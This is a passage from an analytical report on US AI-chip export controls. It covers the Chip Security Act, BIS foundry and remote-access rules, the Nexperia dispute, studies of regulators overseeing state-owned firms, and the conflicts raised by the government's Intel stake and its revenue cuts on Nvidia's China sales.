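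Pressure on them grew in November, after news of an undisclosed relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean buyer under investigation. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Weeks earlier, the company had called diversion "insignificant". Huang's answer makes it harder to argue that smuggling is too rare to justify tracking chips, though it does not establish how many chips are involved.

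The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time on the same day, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, an advocate of AI safety laws, guesses that there is up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures will pass, without specifying which. As of early December the bill was not law, and negotiators could still change its wording.

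### Objections from both sides

The June text partly addresses the security objection described earlier. It would require Commerce to study whether stronger mechanisms introduced new vulnerabilities and to prioritize reducing them.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* says opponents may misrepresent the bill as calling for GPS tracking, geofencing or kill switches. The later versions don't call for these, but the worry had some basis. The July 2025 redraft also included a clause on ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. Commerce would at first only have studied these methods, but a chip that its maker can slow down or disable is close to what the opponents feared. The August version dropped this clause too.

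Companies also fear losing customers to foreign rivals whose chips carry no checks. Supporters reply that verification could make exports easier. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* argues that software checks would let companies prove responsible conduct without giving up speed or profit. Under the June text, Commerce would be asked to recommend looser controls for chips that carry the mechanisms, but the text does not guarantee any. Commerce, which holds the government's Intel shares, could also waive the requirements after consulting three other departments. It could do so only if the requirements would unduly burden American competitiveness and existing powers could not deal with unchecked foreign chips, and it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

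Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, argues that the bill is too weak. The text calls for "periodic" audits, and an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can bring chips back or hide evidence that they are gone. Rehman wants random visits, as in nuclear inspections. Avellar and Grunewald's proposal to recall randomly chosen chips uses the same idea. The objection is sound, but the June text does not prevent Commerce from making its audits unannounced.

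Rehman's complaint about deadlines is harder to answer. If the president signed the June text on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have until late July 2027 to report to Congress, late September to propose rules and the end of the year to bring them into force. Its first review of stronger checks would be due at the end of 2028, and Commerce could take until the end of 2030 to require them. It could move faster, but the first rules would rely on techniques that were feasible when the act became law, so chips that went on sale in 2028 might carry checks designed for chips from 2026.

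### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS issued the foundry due diligence rule in January 2025, after Huawei had obtained TSMC-made chips through an intermediary. The rule reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip, whatever the customer says it is for.

The original rule gave the foundry two main ways to overcome this presumption. It could show that BIS had approved the designer or treated it as authorized. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packager could confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, too few for a leading AI processor. The second route matters because a foundry can count transistors itself but has to rely on what it is told about the real customer, so an order like Sophgo's should raise suspicion.

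Foundries must also collect vetting forms on certain designers and send BIS the quarterly reports mentioned earlier. These records show who ordered the chips, but not which data centres the chips end up in.

Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in a July 2026 letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, that the rule had lost much of its force. She explained that the presumption only determines what kind of chip the foundry is dealing with, and that another rule has to require a licence for that kind of chip for a given country. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS also issued in January 2025, had required one worldwide, but in May 2025 Commerce announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it. A front company in Singapore or Malaysia might then have been able to order AI chips from a foundry without a licence.

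The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had testified that supplying a Chinese front company would still be illegal. Warren replied that he had not confirmed that BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement. Both points can be true, but the prohibition Kessler described offers little protection if the foundry doesn't know that its customer is a front. Warren is a political opponent of the administration, and her letter identifies a gap in the law but doesn't show that any particular chips went through it. She asked for the foundries' quarterly reports and vetting forms under a law that entitles senior members of the relevant committees to information BIS has collected.

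BIS has since closed at least part of the gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule restored licence requirements for several groups of countries and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It also narrowed the ways foundries and packagers can overcome the presumption. A front company registered outside these countries might still escape the licence requirement.

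### The remote-access rule

The November rule took effect on the 19th and was mainly intended to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they are not allowed to import. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

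The rule restricts rentals of computing power by controlling the chips. It now requires a licence for advanced chips used in a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. It also applies to companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries. If a data centre in Malaysia rents a large cluster to the Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company, the customer counts as Chinese. A customer could still evade the rule by hiding its owners, so enforcement depends on how well operators check who is renting.

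The licence requirement for the five added countries has an exception for qualifying American companies and their subsidiaries. Whoever exports or otherwise transfers chips under the exception has to report the transaction. BIS can learn from these reports which American-owned sites received chips without a licence, but not how customers use the chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually attributes the writing of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, although BIS issued it. Evidently, parts of the government other than Commerce's own licensing office could also shape chip controls.

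### How far usage reporting exists in law

The table compares the records these measures produce with those from Data Center Validated End User status, a special approval that already requires operators to keep inventories.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Who supplies the records | What they contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validated End User status | In force, for approved data centres only | Operator | Chip inventories, with reports twice a year |
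| Foundry due diligence rule | In force, with a disputed gap in enforcement | Foundry | Quarterly reports and vetting forms on some designers |
| Remote-access rule | In force since 19 November | Exporter, re-exporter or transferor | Transactions under the exception for American companies |
| Chip Security Act, June text | Not law | Companies in the supply chain, if Commerce asks | Locations and users of chips; possibly failed checks |

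None of these duties appears to require regular reports of how many chip-hours each customer used or what kind of work the chips did. American law is therefore much closer to location reporting than to full usage reporting. The remote-access rule moves operators partway towards usage reporting, since they must measure how much computing power a Chinese customer uses to tell whether they are supplying a "significant" amount. Once operators keep that record, the government could require them to send it in, and it would not need to buy shares in a cloud provider to do so.

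### Nexperia

The Dutch case shows what a government can do in an emergency. Nexperia, which is based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple, cheap components, such as diodes and transistors, that carmakers use in large numbers. The dispute was about who would control its technology and factories, not about smuggling, and Nexperia's products are not AI chips.

American export controls were already putting pressure on the company. The United States placed Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024, and on 29 September 2025 it extended such restrictions to companies that listed firms at least half owned. Dutch court documents later showed that American officials had told the Dutch government in June that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to gain an exemption. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure. The dispute then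 developed quickly:

1. On 30 September, economy minister Vincent Karremans issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used in this way before. For a year, Nexperia could not move assets or technology, or make certain other major changes, without his consent. Ordinary production could continue.
2. On 1 October, at the request of other Nexperia managers, a company-law court in Amsterdam suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who had also founded Wingtech. Days later it placed almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management.
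3. On 4 October, China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting many of their products. This was a powerful response, because about 70 percent of the chips that Nexperia made in Europe went to China for packaging.
4. Carmakers began to run short. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico, and European manufacturers warned of stoppages. Nexperia's Chinese arm told staff to disregard instructions from the Netherlands, and headquarters stopped sending it wafers.
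5. After a trade truce between the United States and China at the end of October, Washington suspended its ownership rule for a year and Beijing began to allow exports again. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November.
6. On 11 February 2026, the Amsterdam court ordered a formal investigation into Nexperia's management and kept Zhang suspended while it proceeded.

The court's measures have lasted longer than the minister's order, which he suspended and which would have expired after a year anyway. The dispute over control moved to the court. Neither the suspension nor the February ruling repaired the split between the Dutch headquarters and the Chinese operations.

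The Dutch economy minister gained a power much like a golden share in Nexperia in a single day, without buying any shares. He could stop Nexperia's owner from moving technology or production out of the country. He could not replace the chief executive, which required a court to act on a complaint from inside the company. The United States also had influence over Nexperia because it could grant or refuse an exemption from its export rules.

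The intervention did a lot of harm, much of it to carmakers that had no part in the dispute. The government could use Dutch law to freeze decisions made in Nijmegen, but it could not keep a packaging plant in Guangdong running, and owning shares would not have changed that. A golden share agreed when Wingtech bought the company might have helped in another way, by letting the government veto particular transfers without suddenly invoking a Cold War law. China might have retaliated anyway, but it would have known about the veto from the start.

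### What shares could still add

Governments can learn about suspicious customers more cheaply by paying informants than by buying shares. The Foundation for American Innovation describes another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected. On a penalty the size of Applied Materials' $252 million, the reward would be between $25 million and $76 million. A sales manager who handles the orders usually knows more about them than a director does, and would have a strong reason to come forward. A shareholder with a director on the board might hear about a suspicious customer before the regulator does, but no state owner is publicly known to have passed on such a warning.

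Ownership could matter more for product plans. Designers settle a chip's hardware years before selling it, and the Chip Security Act would not direct Commerce to require physical changes for location checks. A state with a controlling stake in a designer could tell it to add a tamper-resistant usage meter or better protection for the secret key to its next chip, but no government has a controlling stake in Nvidia or AMD. Governments can also fund such features through research grants or require them in the chips they buy. No state shareholder is publicly known to have pressed a company to add location verification or usage reporting to an AI chip.

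Shares might also keep strict checks in place when the law changes, but the owner is usually the same government that changed it. The AI Diffusion Rule lasted about four months before Commerce said it would not enforce it, and a company could have kept strict checks after that if its owner wanted them. But when Commerce took shares in Intel, it removed the export-compliance terms from the company's grant agreement. A state fund with its own mandate might be steadier, if that mandate included export compliance. An act of Congress would be harder to abandon than a regulation, although the June text includes a waiver that would let Commerce set the requirements aside.

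## Evidence from other industries on governments that regulate firms they own

No controlled study has tested whether state ownership makes a government more lenient about chip exports. Few chip companies have state owners, and those companies' products were diverted, when they were, in very different circumstances. But governments have long owned power stations, hospitals and oil companies while enforcing pollution rules against them, and for a few years the United States owned most of General Motors while regulating the safety of its cars. These cases are the closest evidence of how a government might treat a chip company it partly owns.

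### Why an owner might be lenient or strict

When a government fines a company it partly owns, it pays some of the fine itself. If it holds a fraction *s* of the shares and the company pays a fine *F* to the treasury, the government's shares lose about *sF* in value. Its net gain is

*F* − *sF* = (1 − *s*)*F*

A government that fines a company it wholly owns gains nothing, because the money only moves from one public account to another. A government with a 10 percent stake still gains 90 cents from every dollar it fines the company.

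An enforcement action can cost a company far more than the fine, for example if customers leave or it loses the right to export. If a government owns a share *s* of the company, the fine is *F*, and the company's market value falls by *V* in total, the government's net gain is *F* − *sV*, which is negative once *V* exceeds *F*/*s*. Suppose a company worth $200 billion pays a fine of $100 million. A government that owns 10 percent of the company loses money overall if the company's value falls by more than $1 billion, or 0.5 percent. Even a government with a small stake can therefore have a financial reason to avoid a public case against a large company. But the officials who decide on the fine receive neither the fine nor the dividends, so this reason matters only if they or their superiors care about the value of the stake.

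Governments that own the firms they regulate may care more about politics. A minister who has presented an investment as a success would be embarrassed if another part of the government prosecuted the company. The company's managers may also know senior officials well enough to ask them to intervene.

Shleifer and Vishny, in *Politicians and Firms*, a 1994 paper, treat the conduct of state companies as the result of bargaining between politicians and managers. In their model, a politician wants a company to employ more people than it needs, because the jobs win support, and offers the manager a subsidy in return. Let *t* be the subsidy, *wL* the wages of the unneeded workers and *α* the share of profits that belongs to private owners. The net cost to the treasury is

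*T* = *αt* + (1 − *α*)*wL*

because the state, as a shareholder, gets back part of the subsidy but also pays part of the wages. If the subsidy is $100 million and the wages are $60 million, the deal costs the treasury $100 million with a private company and $60 million with one the state owns entirely. With a 10 percent stake it costs $96 million, almost the same as with no stake at all. Politicians can make such deals with private companies too, and a small shareholding barely changes the price.

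Control matters more in this model. If bribery is impossible, moving control from politicians to managers reduces the number of unneeded jobs. Once managers are in control, who receives the profits makes no difference, unless politicians face a limit on subsidies to profitable companies. Shleifer and Vishny did not model law enforcement, but lenient enforcement could take the place of the subsidy and would not need money from a budget.

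Ownership could also improve compliance, since a state owner can accept lower profits, hear about problems from directors it appoints and, if it has control, order a repair without going to court. But these advantages only help if the owner wants the company to comply. Shleifer and Vishny doubt that governments' ignorance is the main problem at state companies, since British governments knew which coal mines were inefficient and kept them open anyway. They also note that state enterprises in Eastern Europe were often among the worst polluters.

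### Public and private utilities in the United States

In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared public agencies and private firms that provide similar services under the same environmental laws. For the Clean Air Act, they studied 3,102 power plants (11 percent publicly owned) and 1,009 hospitals (18 percent publicly owned) from 2000 to 2011. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they studied 4,277 water utilities (about 89 percent publicly owned) that each served at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013.

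They used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of ownership while holding other measured differences constant. They adjusted the clean-air comparison for a facility's size and type, and the water comparison for a utility's size, age and water source. They adjusted both for earlier violations and enforcement, local income and unemployment, and differences between states and years. To compare penalties, they looked only at facilities that had broken the rules.

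| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of clean-air rules | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority clean-air violation | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations of drinking-water rules | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations of drinking-water rules | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction for a clean-air breach | Almost no difference | No |
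| Fine for a clean-air breach | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action over a drinking-water violation | About 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The evidence that public facilities break the rules more often is stronger than the evidence that regulators treat them more leniently, because only one of the three penalty results is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro give some weight to the drinking-water penalty result anyway, since their data cover nearly every utility of that size. The differences in violations are also modest. Just over 11 percent of plants and hospitals were in breach of clean-air rules in a typical year, and public ownership raised the probability of a breach by about one percentage point.

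The gap in monitoring violations is the most relevant result for chip controls. A utility commits a monitoring violation when it fails to take enough water samples, analyse them properly or report the results on time. Konisky and Teodoro consider these violations a better test of management than health violations, which a polluted river may cause. Most breaches of location verification or usage reporting would probably also be failures to keep records, answer a check or send in a report.

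Konisky and Teodoro attribute the difference in violations to the incentives that managers face. A private utility can often recover the cost of new equipment from its customers, whereas a public manager may need politicians to approve a higher charge or a larger budget. A private company that breaks the law can also lose customers and market value, sometimes more than it pays in fines. A public agency rarely faces competition and has a better chance of persuading courts or legislators to excuse its violations. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court decisions over its Tellico Dam and then obtained an exemption through legislation.

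Regulators also find public agencies harder to punish than private firms. A fine on a city's water utility falls on the people the regulator is trying to protect, and closing the utility would leave them without water. Regulators may see the utility's managers as fellow public servants, too.

Local governments owned most of the public facilities, while state agencies and the federal Environmental Protection Agency enforced the laws. The gap in fines therefore probably does not come from regulators protecting their own government's investment. The gap is better evidence of political sympathy, or of reluctance to punish the public, than of a financial conflict of interest.

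Other differences between public and private facilities could explain the study's results. Public hospitals, for instance, may treat poorer patients and have less money for repairs, and data on local poverty capture this only roughly. When Konisky and Teodoro extended the clean-air comparison to all types of facility that report to the federal government, they no longer found a significant difference in violations. They suggest that the wider group was too varied for a good comparison, which is plausible, but the original result may not hold for every industry.

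An earlier study of water systems by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec (2008) concluded instead that ownership made little difference to compliance once other factors were equal. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the study did find several differences, and that its results broadly agree with theirs after allowing for differences in method. They are defending their own conclusion, so the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about the size of the effect.

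### China's central state companies

Eaton and Kostka (2017), in *Central Protectionism in China*, studied companies owned by China's central government, which are much more powerful than an American water utility. They collected 2,370 reported violations of environmental rules between 2004 and 2016, most of them from local regulators' reports that an environmental group had gathered online. Six electricity and oil companies accounted for 62 percent of the violations. Eaton and Kostka also conducted more than 190 interviews with officials, managers and others between 2010 and 2012.

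Eaton and Kostka use the term "central SOE problem" for the defiance of environmental rules by state-owned enterprises (SOEs) that belong to China's central government. They give two main causes: environmental regulators are too weak to enforce the rules, and the central government shelters its own companies, which they call "central protectionism". SASAC, the state body that supervises these companies, appraised their senior managers mainly on profits and returns, though it added energy savings and emissions in 2010. The environment ministry had no part in these appraisals. Many company heads also outranked their regulators. Of the roughly 120 companies under SASAC in 2010, 54 had a head with the rank of a full minister, while the environment agency had become a full ministry only in 2008.

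Officials in one district of Shanxi province tried to make two state-owned power companies save energy. They appealed to the city, then the province and finally the parent company's headquarters in Beijing, without success. They also worried that the companies might cut off the district's electricity if officials pushed too hard. As with American water utilities, part of the problem was that the regulator depended on what the company produced.

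Some power companies took government subsidies for equipment that removes sulphur from smoke but did not run it properly. A local agency in Inner Mongolia cut one such company's subsidies and fined it 17 million yuan. A rule requiring chips to have location checks could fail in the same way if owners left the feature switched off and regulators looked only at whether it was there.

Regulators won other cases. In 2013 the city of Anqing fined the oil company Sinopec 90,000 yuan. The amount was trivial for a company that large, but Eaton and Kostka describe the fine as daring because local regulators usually lacked the authority to charge companies owned by the central government. The city's new environmental chief was a former vice mayor with support from Beijing. In another case, a court froze 22 bank accounts belonging to an oil field run by PetroChina after it refused to pay for pollution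 damage, and the company returned to negotiations.

The database contains no private companies, so it does not show that state companies break the rules more often than private ones. Large power stations would produce many violations whoever owned them. Eaton and Kostka also acknowledge that earlier research had usually blamed small private firms and former village enterprises. Their evidence is more useful for explaining how a state company can resist a regulator than for measuring how often this happens.

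Some evidence points the other way. Managers of central companies often hope for government posts, so they have a reason to follow orders. Eaton and Kostka say that a 2016 study by Li and Chan, which compared large state companies with other firms, gives this argument "some qualified support". Both accounts can be right, since a manager who wants promotion will do what the owner rewards. For most of the period Eaton and Kostka studied, the owner mainly rewarded profit and growth. A state owner that judged managers by their export compliance might get a different result.

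### General Motors and the safety regulator

General Motors (GM) is a closer comparison for a large American chip company. The US government rescued GM in December 2008, took a majority stake in 2009 and sold its last shares in December 2013. Throughout this period, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Transportation Department, investigated defects in the cars of GM and its competitors. The Treasury held the shares, so the owner and the regulator were different departments.

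Critics first accused the government of treating Toyota, a GM competitor, too harshly. In early 2010 Toyota was recalling about 8 million vehicles because of unintended acceleration, and Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood had publicly criticized the company. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that a government regulating an industry in which it held major stakes had an unavoidable conflict of interest. It calculated that taxpayers would recover their money only if GM were worth at least $83 billion. GM's highest-ever market value was $60 billion.

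At a congressional hearing that February, Representative Jeff Flake urged the regulator to be careful not to take sides. According to PBS NewsHour's *LaHood on Toyota*, LaHood called the idea that the government would ignore GM's problems because it owned 60 percent of the company "nonsense". He pointed out that manufacturers had recalled 23 million cars in three years, most of them not Toyotas. Gasgoo's *U.S. says no GM ownership conflicts in Toyota case* quotes him calling the conflict argument "baloney". His figures were a weak defence, because most of those three years came before the government owned GM, and the total does not show which complaints the regulator had ignored.

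The next accusation came after a Chevrolet Volt, GM's electric car, caught fire. At a hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives in January 2012, lawmakers asked whether a conflict of interest had influenced the administration's response. The hearing opened with the argument that the president had become politically dependent on GM's success. The president could have had that interest even if the government had owned no GM shares, since the government also offered buyers of the car a $7,500 tax credit.

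The most serious case began in February 2014, two months after the government's final share sale, when GM started recalling cars with faulty ignition switches. A bump or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the switch, stopping the engine and disabling the air bags. GM eventually recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States, and its compensation fund linked more than 110 deaths to the defect.

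The Federalist's *GM Sure Recalled a Lot of Cars Right After the Feds Sold* (2014), an opinion article, presented the timing of the recalls as suspicious. Roll Call's *Critics of GM Bailout Wonder Whether Government Ownership Hindered Response* (2014) reported that the president of a conservative watchdog group asked Congress to investigate whether ownership had influenced the delay. When asked whether it had, Attorney General Eric Holder replied, "I'm not sure that is necessarily true."

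The fullest account of the regulator's part is in the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015). The auditors found that the regulator had received information about the defect since 2003 and missed it both before and during state ownership:

- In 2007 GM gave the regulator a police report that linked the switch to an air bag failure in a fatal crash. Two employees reviewed the case without noting the link. That November a panel considered investigating the air bags and decided not to, more than a year before the bailout.
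- In 2008 the employee responsible for watching the problem left, and nobody took over the task.
- In February 2010, when the government owned most of GM, a screener considered reviving the investigation proposal but dropped it because the rate of complaints appeared to be falling.
- In 2012 GM began sending reports in a file format that the regulator's software could not read. Of 13 reports that the auditors thought might concern the defect, staff read one before the recall.

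The auditors blamed poor data, a lack of training and weak supervision. One employee screened about 330 complaints a day, deciding on each in seconds, and three people who analysed air bag failures had no training in air bags. The auditors did not name state ownership as a cause, but they were examining the regulator's procedures and did not test whether anyone had pressured it.

One of the auditors' figures does fit the theory of leniency. Between early 2013 and the recall, the initial screener passed on only 3 percent of complaints about the affected GM cars for closer review, compared with about 10 percent of complaints in general. There is also an innocent explanation, because the screener gave engine problems a low priority and many owners reported stalled engines. The auditors did not compare similar complaints about other carmakers before and after the bailout, which would be a better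 test.

The regulator was also slow to act against other companies. The auditors found that a maker of recreational vehicles had failed to send in required safety reports for about ten years. The regulator discovered this in 2004 and did nothing until 2014.

Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, who had a political reason to blame the bailout, published their own findings in September 2014. The committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) describes missed opportunities to identify the defect. PBS's *Safety agency mishandled GM recall, House panel says* (2014) lists the regulator's failings as misunderstanding how the cars worked, lacking accountability and not sharing information. According to the committee, the regulator should have found the defect seven years earlier, which was again before the government owned GM.

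In NHTSA's *General Motors Consent Order* (2014), GM admitted that it had not reported the defect on time and agreed to pay the maximum civil penalty of $35 million. The government had already sold its shares by then, so the penalty does not show how it would have treated GM while it was still an owner.

On this evidence, incompetence explains the ignition-switch failure better than government ownership does. Favouritism might still have made a bad process slightly worse after 2009, and an audit of procedures could easily miss that. Suspicion of favouritism also did some harm in itself, because LaHood had to defend his department's motives when he should have been able to discuss the safety of the cars.

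### What applies to a 10 percent stake

A passive stake of about 10 percent in a listed chip company differs from all these cases. Private investors own most of the company and expect a profit, and the government does not choose its managers. The table shows which effects would probably remain.

| Effect of ownership | Nearest evidence | With a passive 10 percent stake |
|---|---|---|
| Managers need political approval to pay for compliance | Konisky and Teodoro | No; the company can use its own revenue or raise capital |
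| A fine only moves public money | Konisky and Teodoro | Very little; private shareholders bear 90 percent |
| The regulator depends on the company's products | Konisky and Teodoro; Eaton and Kostka | Yes, but it would without a stake too |
| Managers outrank the regulator | Eaton and Kostka | No, though they may still have access to senior officials |
| Officials want to avoid embarrassment over an investment | Accusations about GM, without proof | Yes, if they have promoted the investment |
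| The owner can order managers to comply | The theory of ownership | No; this needs control |
| The owner learns about problems early | The theory of ownership | Only with a board seat or a right to information |

A government with a passive stake therefore loses nearly all the ways an owner could improve compliance but still has some of the reasons to be lenient. Its conflict of interest is probably smaller than with a fully state-owned company, though none of these studies measures it. The 20 percent gap in fines that Konisky and Teodoro found would be a poor estimate for a company such as Intel, because it comes from public agencies that cannot go out of business.

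The American car industry may offer a better comparison. In 2009 the Treasury took a majority stake in GM and nearly 10 percent of Chrysler, while Ford remained entirely private. The same safety regulator oversaw all three companies. A researcher could separate the effect of a small stake from that of a controlling one by comparing how quickly the regulator opened investigations into similar complaints about each company before and during the bailout.

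## The US government as shareholder, revenue collector and export enforcer

The Commerce Department holds the government's shares in Intel and, through BIS, also licenses and polices the company's exports. During the rescue of General Motors, by contrast, the Treasury held the shares while the Transportation Department investigated the cars. The government has also claimed part of the revenue from some of Nvidia's and AMD's sales to China. The United States is therefore a good place to look for evidence of whether a financial interest weakens the enforcement of chip controls.

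### Two jobs in one department

Different officials negotiate stakes and investigate smugglers, but both groups answer to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A Commerce lawyer made the government's offer to Intel in August 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, reports directly to Lutnick. David Peters, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, oversees the investigations.

A typical smuggling case has three stages:

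1. Agents follow up a tip or a suspicious pattern of shipments. They ask the exporter for records and, if the host country agrees, visit the buyer.
2. If they find a violation, BIS can propose a fine or refer the case to the Justice Department for prosecution.
3. A committee of several departments, chaired by Commerce, can put the buyer on the Entity List, so that exporters need a licence to supply it.

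A senior official could slow a case at any stage without formally closing it, for example by asking for another review. The Justice Department provides some protection against such delays because it can bring charges without Commerce's approval, though it often relies on evidence collected by Commerce's agents.

### What the Intel shares are worth

The government paid $8.9 billion for its Intel shares. Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026) valued them at about $36 billion on 24 April 2026, a paper gain of almost $27 billion. Their value peaked at about $61 billion in June and was more than $40 billion in July. At the late-November share price of $57.40, the 433.3 million shares were worth about $24.9 billion.

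At the April value, a 5 percent fall in Intel's share price would cost the government

0.05 × $36 billion = $1.8 billion

on paper. That is six times the $300 million that Seagate paid in 2023 and about seven times the $252 million that Applied Materials paid in February 2026, two of the largest fines BIS has ever imposed. A government that cared only about money would therefore worry much more about the share price than about the fine.

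The last column of the table shows how far Intel's share price would have to fall for the government's loss on its shares to equal a $300 million fine.

| Date | Value of the stake | Loss if the price falls 5% | Fall that cancels a $300 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, at the purchase price | $8.9 billion | $0.4 billion | 3.4% |
| April 2026 | $36 billion | $1.8 billion | 0.8% |
| June 2026, at the peak | $61 billion | $3.1 billion | 0.5% |
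| Late November 2026 | $24.9 billion | $1.2 billion | 1.2% |

Intel's shares can easily move 1 percent on an ordinary day. Between June and early November, the government's stake lost about $37 billion in value with no known export case against the company. An official who wanted to protect the stake would find it hard to tell whether dropping an investigation had affected its value.

Any profit from the government's Intel stake goes to the Treasury, not to individual officials, and only once the government sells. The Next Web's *US government’s Intel stake jumps 300% to $36B* notes that the government has not explained when or how it plans to sell.

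The political motive is more plausible. The investor blog post *The United States of Intel* (2026) reports that President Trump has said the country made more than $30 billion on Intel stock. An export case against Intel would make the investment look less successful, and Commerce officials would know that.

### Intel and ACM Research

The closest thing to a test of this motive is a dispute over Intel's suppliers. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Intel had tested two machines from ACM Research, an American company that operates largely in Asia. The machines use liquid chemicals to remove material from silicon wafers. Intel was considering them for 14A, its most advanced manufacturing process, due for an initial launch in 2027.

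The United States had put ACM's subsidiaries in Shanghai and South Korea on the Entity List a year earlier. The list restricts what companies may send to a listed firm but does not generally stop them from buying its products. Intel could have broken the rules by giving a listed subsidiary controlled technical information during the tests. Reuters had no evidence that Intel broke any rules, according to The Standard's *Intel has tested chipmaking tools from firm with sanctioned China unit*.

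In March 2026, six senators, three from each party, wrote to Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, warning that ACM could learn about Intel's manufacturing processes and pass that knowledge to Chinese chipmakers with military links (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They asked whether Intel had consulted BIS before the tests, how it screened its suppliers, and whether it would stop using equipment from companies with listed affiliates unless BIS approved.

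The senators also cited the government's stake when they asked what Intel had done to ensure that taxpayers' money did not undermine export controls. Public ownership can evidently make legislators feel entitled to ask more of a company, which may encourage it to be careful. But senators wrote similar letters to Nvidia and its regulators, and the terms that Commerce deleted from Intel's grant agreement would have been a firmer basis for these questions.

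BIS has taken no publicly known enforcement action against Intel since the government bought shares in the company. This is poor evidence of favouritism, because nobody has identified a violation that BIS ignored. ACM told Reuters that it had delivered several machines to American customers, so Intel may not have been the only recipient, and BIS is not known to have punished any of them.

Tan also had a connection to ACM unrelated to the state. Walden International, the venture capital firm he founded, invested in ACM in 2019, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel tests chipmaking tools from sanctioned China-focused tool maker, report claims*. If BIS had treated Intel leniently, it would be hard to tell whether the reason was the government's shares, Tan's access to the White House or the weakness of the case.

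### The 15 percent cut on the H20

The government's share of Nvidia's Chinese sales is a more direct financial interest, because BIS decides whether those sales happen. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker AI chip, to stay within the limits the United States set in 2023. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China after all, but in July it said it would grant licences.

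Nvidia and AMD agreed in August 2025 to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales of the H20 and AMD's equivalent, the MI308. Trump said he first asked for 20 percent and Huang negotiated it down.

Collecting this money raised legal problems. The Constitution bans taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the government from charging a fee to consider a licence application. A company that needs the licence has little choice but to pay, though supporters of the arrangement could call the payment voluntary. By November 2025 Commerce still had not published a regulation setting out how the companies should pay.

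The government also had little revenue to collect. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 after its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible tracking features and back doors. Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025. Even if the government had taken 15 percent of all those sales, it would have received $7.5 million, less than 0.1 percent of what it paid for its Intel shares.

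### The 25 percent cut on the H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved customers in China, and that the United States would receive 25 percent of the proceeds. Trump called the payment a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), and the government imposed it as a tariff in January 2026.

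The arrangement relies on the route the chips take:

1. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. Without special conditions, Nvidia could send them straight to China.
2. To qualify for a licence under a BIS rule of January 2026, the chips must pass tests at an independent laboratory in the United States.
3. Nvidia therefore has to import them first, and it pays a 25 percent tariff. Trump imposed this under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, a 1962 law on imports that threaten national security. Chips for American data centres are among the exceptions.
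4. After testing, Nvidia can export the chips to its licensed customer in China.

The government thus taxes the chips when they enter the country rather than when they leave. A court might still decide that a tariff on goods only passing through is effectively an export tax, but that would be harder to argue than in the case of the 15 percent deal.

Under the January rule, BIS considers each application for these sales individually, whereas it previously presumed that it would refuse them. The rule also sets strict terms. The exporter must show that the sales will not cause shortages for American customers or take manufacturing capacity away from them. The company's total sales of a chip to China may not exceed half its US sales of that chip, measured by computing power. The buyer must also screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.

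The rule requires an American laboratory to test every licensed H200, but only to check that the chip is no more powerful than the rule allows. During the same visit, a technician could also record the chip's serial number, test its signing key and enter both in a register for later location checks.

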